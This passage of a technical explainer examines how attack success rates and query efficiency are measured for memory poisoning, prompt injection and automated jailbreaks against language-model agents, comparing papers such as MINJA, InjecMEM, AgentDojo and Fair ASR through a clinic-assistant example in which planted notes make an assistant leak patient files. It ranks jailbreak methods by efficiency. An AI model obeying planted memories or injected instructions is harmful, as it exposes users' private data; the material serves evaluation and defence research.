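1. The agent writes the attacker's content to its memory.
2. It retrieves that content in a later session.
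3. The model accepts the content as a fact or as an instruction to follow.
4. The agent carries out the action.

Suppose an attacker makes 200 attempts to plant a note saying that copies of patient files should go to an outside address. After each attempt, a receptionist starts a new session and asks the assistant to send a file. The assistant has stored the note in 150 of the 200 cases. It retrieves the note in 90 of those and decides to follow it in 60. It sends a file to the attacker in 45, because the mail tool rejects the other 15 messages. The end-to-end success rate is 45 / 200, or

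75% stored × 60% retrieved × 50% acted on = 22.5%.

The 50 percent figure combines the last two stages, since 60 / 90 × 45 / 60 = 45 / 90. A paper could report any of these four figures as its attack success rate.

The rate at which a memory is retrieved is easy to confuse with the rate at which a retrieved memory leads to the attacker's action. *Hidden in Memory* gives 60–89 percent as the second rate in its abstract, but as the retrieval rate in its introduction. The paper's results match the abstract, and the retrieval rate in those tests was 94–98 percent.

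### When the rates can be multiplied

Multiplying the storage, retrieval and action rates gives the end-to-end rate if each rate is a share of the cases that passed the previous stage and all the rates come from the same cases. Multiplying averages from separate experiments can give the wrong result. Suppose half of the attacker's notes look harmless, and the assistant stores all of these and acts on 90 percent of the ones it retrieves. The other half look suspicious, so it stores 50 percent and acts on 10 percent of the ones it retrieves. Averaged over all the notes, the storage rate is 75 percent and the action rate is 50 percent. If the assistant retrieves 60 percent of the stored notes of each kind, multiplying the averages gives 22.5 percent. The true end-to-end rate is 28.5 percent, because the assistant stores more of the harmless-looking notes and is also more likely to act on them.

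Experimenters sometimes have good reason to test the stages separately. In *Hidden in Memory*, one model stored so few of the attacker's memories that almost no cases would have been left for testing the later stages. The experimenters therefore tested retrieval and use on equal numbers of cases for every model.

In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, the agent updates its memory only when a session ends and retrieves from it only before a session starts. Text that it reads in one session therefore can't reach it through memory until the next. If a poisoned document makes the agent send a file in the same session, the attack is an ordinary prompt injection (an instruction hidden in content that the model processes), and counting it would inflate the success rate of the memory attack.

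Papers differ on how far an attack must progress to count as a success. *MemoryDojo* counts a session as a success only if the agent's actions and response carry out the attacker's objective. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) also counts a change in the agent's plan or recommendation. Of the 90 retrievals in the clinic, 45 are successes under the stricter rule and 60 under the looser one.

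The first stage also needs a success rule. *Hidden in Memory* uses a language model to judge whether the stored memory keeps the attacker's intended meaning. Searching for the attacker's exact words would miss some successful writes, because an agent may summarise or reword what it stores. Counting every new memory could include harmless information the agent saved from the same document.

### Published definitions

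The table compares measures from three papers that use similar names.

| Measure | Denominator | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| MINJA: injection success rate (ISR) | The attacker's queries | The agent produces the attacker's reasoning, ready to be stored |
| MINJA: ASR | Later test queries about the victim | The response contains the attacker's reasoning |
| *InjecMEM*: retrieval success rate | Later queries on the target topic | The agent retrieves the planted record |
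| *InjecMEM*: ASR-c (conditional) | Queries for which it retrieved the record | The agent gives the attacker's output |
| *InjecMEM*: ASR-j (joint) | All later queries on the topic | Retrieval and the attacker's output |
| *MIND*: ASR-r | Retrieval operations | The agent retrieves a poisoned record |
| *MIND*: ASR-a | Cases in which it retrieved a poisoned record | The record influences the agent |
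| *MIND*: ASR-t | Test questions | The final answer is wrong, for any reason |

#### MINJA

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, introduced MINJA and tested it on agents for health records, online shopping and general questions. In one test, the attacker wants the agent to look up patient B whenever somebody asks about patient A, the victim. For each pair, they sent 10 or 15 attack queries, mixed with 30 or 50 ordinary ones, and then 10 or 30 test queries about the victim. The average injection success rate (ISR) was 98.2 percent and the average attack success rate (ASR) 76.8 percent.

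Multiplying these two rates would count failed injections twice, because Dong and colleagues measured ASR after sending all the attack queries, whether or not each had worked. The rates also have different denominators. ISR is a share of injection attempts, while ASR is a share of test queries, and a single stored record can affect every later query. If the clinic's assistant stored one of 15 malicious records and that record misled it on all 30 test queries, ISR would be 6.7 percent and ASR 100 percent. In one test of the shopping agent, ISR was 93.3 percent and ASR was 96.7 percent, which would be impossible if ASR were the share of attempts that passed every stage.

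ISR also measures storage only indirectly, because it counts what the agent generates in response to an attack query. This makes no difference for the health-records and question-answering agents, which store everything. But the shopping agent stores only the records of tasks it completed correctly, so ISR may count outputs that it never stores.

#### InjecMEM and persistence

In *InjecMEM*, the attacker plants one record about a subject such as health, and the experimenters then send about 50 queries on that subject. With MemoryOS, a memory system for agents, the agent retrieved the record for 46.5 percent of queries and gave the attacker's output in 76.6 percent of those cases. Multiplying the two rates gives the paper's joint rate, 35.6 percent of all queries. With MemGPT, another memory system, the rates were 37.2 percent and 48.6 percent, which multiply to 18.1 percent.

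An attack can succeed at the retrieval stage and fail entirely at the output stage. When the experimenters replaced the optimised command in the planted record with a plain instruction, the agent still retrieved the record for 59.4 percent of first queries but never gave the attacker's output.

An attack on memory also has to last, because the agent keeps adding records that compete with the planted one. *InjecMEM* measures this with retrieval rates for the first query on the topic after the injection (@1), the first ten (@10) and the first 50 (@50).

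| Planted text | @1 (%) | @10 (%) | @50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraph on the topic | 58.1 | 25.2 | 8.8 |
| InjecMEM | 61.4 | 42.6 | 35.4 |

On the first query, the two texts are almost equally easy to retrieve. The @50 figures include the first ten queries, so they understate how much the texts differ later. For queries 11 to 50 alone, the retrieval rate is 4.7 percent for the ordinary paragraph, calculated as (50 × 8.8 − 10 × 25.2) / 40, and 33.6 percent for InjecMEM.

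The overall retrieval rate of 46.5 percent is the average of InjecMEM's three figures in the table, so it doesn't describe any particular period. If the conditional rate stayed at 76.6 percent throughout, the joint rate would be 47 percent on the first query and 27 percent over the first 50. Retrieval of the planted record might also decline faster in practice, because the experimenters added only conversations about other subjects after the injection, whereas a clinic's assistant would keep receiving health questions.

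#### MIND and ordinary mistakes

*MIND* reports an end-to-end rate, ASR-t, that counts every wrong final answer, including mistakes the agent would have made without an attack. The table shows its results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, with the model Qwen3-8B and an attacker who plants records directly in memory. Distil is a small trained classifier that screens retrieved records, and PPL removes records whose wording is statistically unusual.

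| Defence | ASR-r (%) | ASR-a (%) | ASR-t (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.34 | 75.12 | 49.15 |
| Distil | 44.72 | 79.16 | 27.46 |
| PPL | 34.24 | 68.06 | 29.59 |
| MIND | 9.76 | 10.16 | 29.17 |

Distil is slightly better than MIND on ASR-t, but with Distil the agent retrieved poisoned records more than four times as often, and those records were almost eight times as likely to influence it. The attack probably didn't cause most of the wrong answers under MIND. If the agent searched its memory four times per question, and each search independently had a 9.76 percent chance of returning a poisoned record, it would retrieve at least one on 34 percent of questions. With an ASR-a of 10.16 percent, the attack would then account for about 3 of the 29 percentage points of wrong answers.

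Results on a second dataset, the multiple-choice test MMLU, give the same impression. With the same model, MIND reduced the injection success rate from 3.09 to 0.23 percent, but ASR-t rose from 17.65 to 21.07 percent. ASR-t is 100 percent minus accuracy, so an evaluator would have to subtract the error rate with a clean memory and the same defence to measure the attack's effect.

### What happens when the memory already holds genuine records

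Many tests start with an empty or nearly empty memory, so a planted record competes with few or no other records for retrieval. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the MINJA attack on a health-records agent with and without existing records in its memory. The attacker wanted the agent to use another patient's data when asked how long a certain patient's last stay in intensive care was. The experimenters tried 50 wordings of the malicious instruction.

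In the more realistic condition, the memory held six genuine records. Four were general health queries, and two were correctly answered queries about the same patient.

| Memory at the start | Attack queries | Records retrieved | ASR, GPT-4o-mini (%) | ASR, Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 | 3 | 62 | 52.94 |
| Six genuine records | 2 | 3 | 6.67 | 0 |
| Six genuine records | 4 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
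| Six genuine records | 4 | 5 | 20 | 13.33 |
| Six genuine records | 4 | 10 | 38 | 27.27 |

Six genuine records were enough to remove most of the attack's success. Doubling the number of attack queries didn't restore it, but retrieving more records partly did, because the prompt then included malicious records alongside the genuine ones.

ISR is hard to interpret in this study because it seems to measure different things for the two models. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 100 percent to 26.67 percent when the memory held genuine records. Sunil and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent selecting the malicious records less often, which would make ISR a retrieval rate. For Llama, where ISR stayed near 100 percent, they treat it as the share of malicious records that the agent stored. If GPT-4o-mini's ISR is a retrieval rate, its success rate given retrieval fell from 62 percent with an empty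 memory to 6.67 / 26.67, or 25 percent. The genuine records would then have both displaced the malicious ones and shown the model how to answer correctly.

The experiment covers one pair of patients and one question, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. Some, including 6.67 and 52.94 percent, don't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 50, which leaves the number of runs unclear.

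Dong and colleagues provide some support for the direction of the effect by varying the number of ordinary queries mixed in with the attack. Increasing that number from 25 to 100 cut MINJA's ASR from 68.9 to 31.1 percent on one health-records dataset, but only from 98.9 to 97.8 percent on the shopping agent. They suggest that queries in the health-records dataset are short and look alike whichever patient they concern, so records about other patients compete with the malicious ones.

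Sunil and colleagues argue that a hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to attack, but this seems too optimistic for some patients. As with planted documents, the number of existing records that resemble the victim's query probably matters more than the total, and a new patient has no earlier records to compete with the attacker's.

*Hidden in Memory* found that existing memories had little effect on storage. GPT-5.4 stored 38.8 percent of attempts without them and 39.7 percent with them, pooled over several attacks and defences. But storage is only the first stage, and existing records have most of their effect at retrieval, which an evaluation that stops at storage would miss.

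### Attacks that take effect in a later session

*Hidden in Memory* tests an attacker who can't talk to the assistant. A user shares a document that contains hidden instructions, and the assistant saves a false memory about the user, such as a preference for sending exported files to a certain address. The experimenters paired documents with attackers' goals to make 700 test cases, 500 about what the assistant says and 200 about what it does. They tested 400 of the goals in new sessions without the document. The user's request was related to the false memory in half of these sessions and unrelated in the rest.

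The table shows the results for goals about actions as percentages. The models saved memories with their own memory tool, and a separate model chose which memories to retrieve.

| Model | Stored | Retrieved, related request | Acted on, related request | Retrieved, unrelated request | Acted on, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 | 13 | 13 |
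| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 | 14 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 95 | 89 | 13 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 | 18 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5 | 95 | 80 | 15 | 11 |

The "acted on" columns show rates for when the memory is already in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on 60 percent of false memories when the request was related, so by this measure it is only moderately safer than the other models. But it stored so few false memories that the product of its three rates is under 4 percent.

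The paper reports end-to-end rates of 3.0 to 66.0 percent for related requests and 0 to 5.0 percent for unrelated ones. The 66.0 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the stage rates, since GPT-5.4's rates multiply to 79 percent. Dependence between the stages can't explain the gap, because if 3 percent of cases fail at storage, 2 percent at retrieval and 17 percent at use, at most 22 percent can fail in total. Even if all the storage failures involved goals tested with related requests, at least 75 percent would succeed. The end-to-end rates must therefore come from different runs or cases.

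#### The memory system changes the rates

How often an agent retrieves false memories depends heavily on how the system selects memories. When the experimenters switched to an embedding-similarity search that always returned the top five memories, it retrieved false memories about actions for 98–99 percent of *unrelated* requests, compared with 13–18 percent in the table. Requests to an agent and memories about how it should work are apparently similar enough for the search to match them. An attacker gains much less from unrelated requests than from related ones because the agent uses the false memories on few of them, but an assistant that handles thousands of requests would still have many chances to go wrong.

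Storage rates also vary. In some assistants, a separate model reads the conversation and decides what to store. When the experimenters tested five models in this role on identical conversations, the models stored between 24.3 and 63.8 percent of the false memories. A storage rate for "GPT-5.4" therefore depends partly on the model that manages its memory.

The experimenters also tried the attack by hand on public chat websites, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. This 96 percent rate is much higher than the 6.5 percent in the table because they picked these cases from attacks that had already succeeded. It shows that successful attacks carry over to the real product, but it doesn't measure how often a new attack would succeed there.

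### Did the agent really do it?

Evaluators can look for an action in the agent's text, in its tool calls or in the resulting state of the environment. These checks can give different results. If the clinic's assistant wrote "I've sent the file" without calling the mail tool, an evaluator who checked only the text would wrongly count a success. An evaluator who checked only the tool calls would wrongly count the 15 messages that the mail tool rejected. Checking the outbox avoids both errors.

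A check of the environment can still miss attacks that don't change it. If the assistant types a patient's name and diagnosis into a web search, the information leaves the clinic, but nothing in the clinic's own systems changes. Such leaks show up only in a log of the tool calls.

Studies of memory attacks use different evidence of success. Dong and colleagues check whether the response contains the attacker's reasoning, which shows that the model accepted the planted record but not always that it completed an action. *Hidden in Memory* runs agents in a simulated environment and uses a language model to judge the log of their actions. For conversations, the judge rates the influence of the false memory from 1 (none) to 4, and any rating above 1 counts as a successful attack. By this rule, the false memory affected 45.5 percent of DeepSeek V4 Pro's conversations. It changed the substance of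 the answer, which corresponds to a rating of 3 or 4, in 38.0 percent.

#### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) is a widely used benchmark for prompt injection against agents with tools. The malicious instructions arrive in the output of a tool, such as the text of an email. Each test, called a security case, pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. Fixed code checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's action, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains. The same behaviour therefore always gets the same verdict, unlike with a language model judge. But the code detects only what its programmer anticipated. If the assistant sends a file to a misspelled version of the attacker's address, a strict check would record a failed attack even though the file may have reached a stranger.

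The benchmark has three main metrics:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves without an attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.
- Targeted ASR is the share of security cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

One minus utility under attack is sometimes called the untargeted attack success rate. Suppose the clinic's assistant solves 90 percent of its tasks without an attack. In 100 security cases, it does only what the user asked in 60, does what the attacker wanted in 25, and does neither in 15. The targeted ASR is 25 percent and the untargeted rate is 40 percent. About ten of those 40 cases would probably have gone wrong without an attack, so the untargeted rate, like ASR-t in *MIND*, should be compared with the results without an attack.

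In some of the 25 hijacked cases, the assistant may also have finished the user's task. These hijackings are the hardest for the user to notice, because everything seems to have worked. AgentDojo's definition of utility under attack excludes them, but an evaluator who checked only whether the user's task was complete would count them as good outcomes.

Measuring utility also shows how much a defence impairs an agent's ordinary work. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks for AgentDojo's tasks, tested the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a filter called PIGuard. The filter reduced a fixed attack's success rate from under 10 percent to zero, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent solved from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. AutoDojo's own attacks still succeeded in 8.2 percent of cases with the filter in place. The fixed attack's success rate alone would not have shown either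 the lost utility or the remaining vulnerability.

Dong and colleagues measure a different kind of utility, the agent's performance on queries that do not concern the victim. Their utility drop is how much this performance falls when the malicious records are present. A small drop means that other users are unlikely to notice the attack. The average drop was under 2 percentage points for the health and shopping agents and 10 points for the question-answering agent. The question-answering tests had only ten questions each, so the 10-point drop amounts to an average of one question per test.

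### Repeated attempts and differences between tasks

An attacker who fails once can often try again. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports Success@N, the share of test cases in which at least one of N separate attempts works. Each attempt generates and tests a new attack, so the measure accounts for randomness in both the search for an attack and the agent's response. *AgentDojo* sometimes tries several different attacks on each case and counts the case as a success if any of them works. Ten attacks that each succeed in 5 percent of cases would together succeed in half of all cases if no two worked on the same case.

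Repeated attempts help an attacker more when successes are spread evenly across tasks than when they are concentrated in a few. Suppose ten attacker tasks have an average success rate of 10 percent on a single attempt. If each task has a 10 percent chance of success on every independent try, the average chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is about 65 percent. If one task always succeeds and the other nine never do, the average stays at 10 percent however often the attacker tries. The single-attempt average is the same in both cases, so evaluators need to repeat the attempts and report the results for each task.

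Attack success also depends on how precisely the user words the request. In *AutoDojo*, attacks on banking tasks with Gemini-2.5-Flash succeeded in 66.7 percent of cases when the request left the choice of action most open, 23.2 percent in the middle group, and 13.9 percent when the request was fully specified. A receptionist who tells a clinic's assistant to "deal with the messages in the inbox" lets it take instructions from those messages, which gives an attacker more opportunity than a request to confirm a particular appointment. A benchmark's average success rate therefore depends on its mix of vague and precise requests.

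### One success, very different harm

Under attack success rate (ASR), sending one patient's record to a stranger and deleting all 1,000 records each count as one success. Suppose attacks make one version of the clinic's assistant send out a single record in 30 of 100 test cases, and make another version delete the whole store in 5 of 100. The first version has an ASR of 30 percent and the second has 5 percent. If the clinic restores the store after each test, the attacks send out 30 records in the first version and delete 5,000 in the second.

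The number of records affected isn't enough to determine which version is worse, because the clinic can restore deleted files from a backup but can't undo the disclosure of a diagnosis to a stranger. As with sensitive records, the evaluator can avoid choosing weights by reporting a separate success rate for each kind of action. The evaluator can also report how much each action affected and whether the clinic could undo it.

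Success rates vary with the kind of harm. In *Hidden in Memory*, when a separate model managed Gemini 3.1 Pro's memory, attempts to plant a memory succeeded 40 percent of the time if it was meant to sabotage the user's work and 13 percent if it was meant to steal data. The average across all goals involving actions was 30 percent. An operator worried mainly about leaks who relied on that average would overestimate the risk of storing such a memory, because the average is more than twice the rate for data theft.

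An attack on memory can also do harm repeatedly. If one planted note makes the clinic's assistant misdirect files in 40 later sessions, the attack has one success when counted by note but 40 when counted by session, and the session count keeps growing until somebody finds and deletes the note.

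## How is query efficiency measured, especially for attacks that generate prompts?

Query efficiency matters most for attacks that generate prompts automatically, because a program can keep trying long after a person would give up. Most research on query efficiency concerns jailbreaks of language models without retrieval, and only some of it carries over to an application like the clinic's.

### A loop with several costs

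Automated prompt generators differ in detail, but most run the same loop:

1. Propose a prompt, often with the help of a second language model.
2. Send it to the target and collect the reply.
3. Judge whether the reply achieves the goal.
4. Stop if it does. Otherwise revise the prompt, usually in light of the reply, and go round again.

Each step uses its own resources, and one iteration of the loop may take one call to the target but ten to the attacker. Evaluators can count at least six things.

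| Count | What it tells you | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | How exposed the attacker is to rate limits and detection | The attacker's own work, and the length of each message |
| Attacker calls | How much work goes into writing prompts | Fixed templates that a person wrote beforehand |
| Judge calls | What it costs to know when to stop | Everything else |
| Tokens | Roughly what a provider would charge | Differences in price between models |
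| Time | How long the attacker has to wait | Differences in hardware and network speed |
| Computation | The total work done by all the models | Which of the models did the work |

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues for measuring computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. FLOPs don't depend on the hardware, and they put a white-box attack that calculates gradients on the same scale as an attack that only sends messages. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues for counting calls to the target instead. Nobody outside the provider can count the FLOPs of a closed model, and two attacks with equal FLOPs may send the target very different numbers of messages. Every black-box attack has to query the target, and anyone can count the replies.

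Counting calls to the target seems more useful for someone defending an application, since those calls are the only part of the attack the defender can see. But the count is a poor measure of the computation in a white-box attack, which can run the model internally many times for each complete reply. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) therefore reports complete replies, FLOPs and seconds separately, and includes the internal runs in its FLOPs.

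### Success in K tries

The formula for a judge's false successes over many attempts works for real successes too. If each of K independent tries succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If every try has an independent 5 percent chance of success, an attack would succeed within 20 tries 64 percent of the time. Under this assumption, evaluators could estimate the chance of success per try by running each test case once, then calculate the success rate for any number of tries.

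The table shows how badly the formula can fail by comparing it with the success rates He and colleagues measured for two attacks, Best-of-N and PAIR, averaged over five target models and 100 forbidden requests. Best-of-N sends randomly altered versions of a request, while PAIR has an attacker model revise the prompt after each reply.

| Target calls | Best-of-N, formula (%) | Best-of-N, measured (%) | PAIR, formula (%) | PAIR, measured (%) |
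|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 38.3 | 27.2 | 3.9 | 29.8 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 38.4 | 7.7 | 36.8 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 78.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 |

Best-of-N comes about as close to independent tries as an attack can, because it doesn't adapt to the replies. The formula still overestimates its success rate by more than 23 percentage points at 10 calls. This is probably because p varies between requests and models, and repeated tries help less when the successes are concentrated in the easy cases.

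PAIR also violates the independence assumption. Its second prompt depends on the reply to its first, so p changes during the search, and the formula predicts less than a seventh of the successes that PAIR had within five calls. (The first-call rate is based on only 4 successes in 500, but no plausible error in it would close that gap.) At 100 calls the formula is almost exactly right, apparently because two errors cancel. It misses both PAIR's quick early improvement and its later tendency to get stuck on hard cases. Evaluators therefore have to measure success at each budget they care about, because the formula can be accurate at one budget and wrong at another.

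### Success within a budget

ASR@B is the share of test cases in which an attack succeeds at least once within B target calls. For n test cases, let sᵢ(B) be 1 if any of the first B replies in case i is a success, and 0 otherwise. Then

ASR@B = (s₁(B) + … + sₙ(B)) / n.

Plotting ASR@b for every b from 1 to B gives the ASR-budget curve. The curve never falls, because a success within five calls is also a success within six. It also shows the smallest budget at which an attack reaches a given ASR, such as 60 percent.

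The definition works only if everyone counts calls in the same way. He et al. count every separately generated reply as a call, including refusals, replies the provider blocked, and replies from a warm-up phase. A batch of ten replies therefore counts as ten calls. Otherwise, an attack could look ten times as efficient just by requesting replies in batches of ten.

ASR@B also assumes that the attack stops at its first success, which the evaluator's judge identifies. A real attacker may not know that an attack has succeeded. Someone trying to get a false dose into the assistant's answer can check the answer, but someone extracting records can't always tell a real record from an invented one, so they might stop too early or keep querying after the attack has succeeded.

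### Counting the failures

Many papers report efficiency as the average number of calls across successful attacks only. This makes an attack that succeeds only in the easiest cases look more efficient than it is. Suppose two attacks on the clinic's assistant each have 100 test cases and a budget of 50 calls per case.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful cases | 10 | 90 |
| Average calls in the successful cases | 2 | 10 |
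| Average calls over all cases | 45.2 | 14 |
| Total calls divided by successes | 452 | 15.6 |

When calls are averaged over successful cases only, A is five times as efficient as B. But A also used 50 calls on each of 90 failed cases. Over all cases, A used more than three times as many calls as B, and 29 times as many per success.

Average target calls (ATC), the measure that He and colleagues use, is the mean number of calls to the target over all cases. A case counts as b calls if the attack first succeeds on call b, and as the full budget B if it never succeeds. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure under the name "average query count".

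The difference can be large. *InceptionRAG*, the attack that splits a false claim between two planted passages, uses at most 25 queries per question. On MS-MARCO with Gemini-2.0-Flash, the paper reports success on 83.3 percent of questions, with an average of 4.1 queries per success. Counting each failure as 25 queries gives 0.833 × 4.1 + 0.167 × 25, or about 7.6 queries per question. The same calculation raises the Natural Questions average from 2.0 to about 4.8. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* also averages over successful runs only, so its figures for different defences exclude the effort spent on failures.

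ATC has a weakness of its own, because a failed case tells us only that B calls weren't enough. The attack might have succeeded on the next call or never, and ATC charges the same for both. The average therefore depends on the budget, and an ATC measured with 20 calls can't be compared with one measured with 100. (Scores that charge failures more than the budget are a way of combining success with cost.)

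#### How the average relates to the curve

ATC is determined by the ASR-budget curve. A case uses its first call whatever happens, and it uses call b + 1 only if the first b calls all failed, which is true of a share 1 − ASR@b of cases. Adding up the calls gives

ATC_B = (1 − ASR@0) + (1 − ASR@1) + … + (1 − ASR@(B − 1)),

where ASR@0 is 0. ATC is the area above the curve, so an attack can have a lower ATC than its rival and still succeed less often in the end.

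He and colleagues report both the ATC for 100 calls and the success rates at six budgets for eight attacks, so readers can check one against the other. The success rate never falls as the budget grows, so the six rates set an upper limit on each ATC. Six of the eight reported ATCs are within their limits. For Best-of-N, the limit is 44.3 calls, but the reported ATC is 46.4. For AutoDAN, the limit is 70.9 and the reported ATC is 81.3. Both attacks work in batches of ten, but counting whole batches would not be enough to explain AutoDAN's ATC. The ATCs for these two attacks are therefore less reliable than their success rates.

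### Eleven attacks with equal budgets

The *Fair ASR* study, published in August 2026, is the broadest comparison of black-box jailbreaks with equal numbers of target calls. Of its 11 attacks, three use fixed human-written templates, one is Best-of-N, and seven use an attacker model. Each attack has a budget of 100 calls per request. The targets are two Llama 3.1 models, two gpt-oss models and GPT-4o. LlamaGuard4, a moderation classifier, judges the replies.

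Which attack has the higher success rate can depend on the call budget. On 200 HarmBench requests against Llama-3.1-8B, TAP (which explores a tree of candidate prompts and drops the weak branches) succeeds on 60.5 percent within 5 calls, compared with 43.5 percent for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N reaches 96.0 percent and TAP 91.5 percent. TAP still has the lower ATC, at 16.2 calls against 27.4, because it gets most of its successes early.

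This reversal doesn't hold for every target model. On GPT-4o, TAP leads by 85.0 percent to 54.5 percent at 100 calls, but on the larger gpt-oss model, Best-of-N leads by 71.0 percent to 22.5 percent. A ranking should therefore be reported with both the call budget and the target model.

The order also changes in the averages over all five models, here on JailbreakBench's 100 requests.

| Attack | ASR@1 (%) | ASR@5 (%) | ASR@30 (%) | ASR@100 (%) |
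|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4 | 83.8 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| Best-of-N | 9.2 | 27.2 | 59.6 | 78.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2 | 24.4 | 55.0 | 77.2 |
| TAP | 16.4 | 36.4 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| PAIR | 0.8 | 29.8 | 43.0 | 54.4 |

Of the eight attacks with curves, PAIR ranks last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. A paper that tested attacks only at five calls would make PAIR look like one of the best.

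CodeAttack, a simple set of eight fixed templates, did surprisingly well. It succeeded on an average of 90.7 percent of the HarmBench requests with at most eight target calls and no attacker calls. Only ReNeLLM did better, even though the other attacks had 100 calls. The comparison leaves out the human work of writing the templates, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

The error analysis resamples the requests 2,000 times. The general shapes of the curves are stable, but some intervals overlap at particular budgets, so small gaps between neighbouring attacks are weak evidence of a real difference. The intervals don't account for variation between runs of the same attack or for mistakes by the judge. Each additional reply gives the judge another chance to report a false success, so the high-budget end of each curve most needs human checking.

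### Trading target calls for attacker calls

ReNeLLM needs few target calls because it screens each rewritten prompt before sending it and rewrites those that fail, so many of its attempts never reach the target. Its table of target calls does not count this screening and rewriting.

He and colleagues plot target calls and attacker calls against each other. For a given success rate, each attack's point gives the smallest target-call budget that reaches that rate and the average number of attacker calls used with that budget. One attack dominates another if it needs no more calls of either kind and fewer of at least one. The attacks that no other attack dominates form the Pareto frontier. These are the results for a success rate of 60 percent on Llama-3.1-8B.

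| Attack | Target-call budget | Average attacker calls | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.46 | Yes |
| TAP | 8 | 16.59 | Yes |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.48 | Yes |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.14 | Yes |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 14 | 17.22 | No |
| GPTFuzzer | 53 | 29.61 | No |

PAIR needs 13 times the target-call budget of ReNeLLM but fewer than half the attacker calls, so neither is more efficient on both counts. An attacker who can run a model locally for free but whose target is closely monitored would prefer ReNeLLM, while one who pays for every attacker call and faces no monitoring might prefer PAIR. PAIR needs fewer calls of both kinds than AutoDAN-Turbo, so AutoDAN-Turbo isn't the best choice for anyone who cares only about these two counts.

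Fewer attacks remain on the frontier as the required success rate rises. At 90 percent, only ReNeLLM (4 target calls and 30.34 attacker calls) and Rainbow Teaming (82 target calls and 19.97 attacker calls) remain. PAIR does not reach 90 percent within 100 calls.

The two axes aren't quite comparable, because target calls are given as a maximum per request and attacker calls as an average. PAIR makes one attacker call for each target call, so its average of 7.14 attacker calls suggests that it averages about seven target calls, well below its budget of 13. Using averages on both axes would make PAIR look better and might remove TAP from the frontier. The attacker calls also exclude ReNeLLM's screening calls, which go to a separate model.

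The number of attacker calls depends heavily on the set-up. In a second experiment, with a different attacker model, dataset and target, ReNeLLM passed 60 percent with one target call and only 3.83 attacker calls, less than a quarter of the number in the first. The attack itself was the same, and the target can't have caused the drop, because all of these attacker calls happen before its first reply. The drop must therefore have come from the attacker model or the requests in the dataset.

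He and colleagues also present their own attack, ReCode, which makes exactly one attacker call per target call. Averaged over five models, it succeeded on 81.0 percent of requests within 20 calls and used 7.00 calls of each kind. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the paper reports an average of 14.26 calls per request in one place and a total of 1,580 calls for 100 requests in another, which is 15.8 each. The provider's content filter blocked 40.4 percent of those 1,580 calls, so leaving blocked calls out of the count would make the attack look much more query-efficient than it was.

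### Attacks that take several turns

In the *Fair ASR* experiments, the target sees only the current prompt. Other attacks use a conversation, which the attacker can continue, rewind to an earlier point or restart with a new approach, and the attacker can also retry the last message. For these attacks, a query budget of ten could mean ten messages or ten conversations.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares five such attacks under two budgets. The larger budget follows each attack's original design and allows up to 50 exchanges with the target. The smaller one allows 10 exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. The table shows the results for GPT-4o on 159 requests, in percent. In the last column, three judges must agree that an attack succeeded, instead of the attack's own judge deciding.

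| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges | Up to 10 exchanges | Up to 10, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTeaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 59.8 |
| CoA | 92.5 | 80.5 | 44.7 |
| FITD | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 67.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 19.5 |

Crescendo moves from fourth place to first. ActorBreaker loses more than half its successes under the tighter budget, probably because much of its strength comes from switching to a new approach when one fails. FITD loses few successes under the tighter budget but most of them under the stricter judging. An evaluator who controlled only the budget or only the judging would still get a misleading ranking.

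Crescendo's score rose by 5 points (eight requests) when its budget went down. That can't happen on an ASR-budget curve, where the smaller budget is part of the larger one. The two columns come from differently configured runs, so the increase gives some idea of how much a result can change for reasons other than the number of exchanges.

The number of exchanges also doesn't show how many tokens are processed, because the model usually has to process the whole conversation again at every turn. If each exchange adds the same amount of text, the tenth call processes ten times as much text as the first, and all ten calls together process 55 times as much, compared with 10 times for ten separate messages.

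### Who pays for learning?

Some prompt generators keep a library of what has worked and use it on later test cases. An attacker might spend 2,000 target calls building a library and then need only 3 calls per case. Leaving out the 2,000 calls makes the attack look far more efficient than it is, while counting all of them toward every case makes it look far less efficient.

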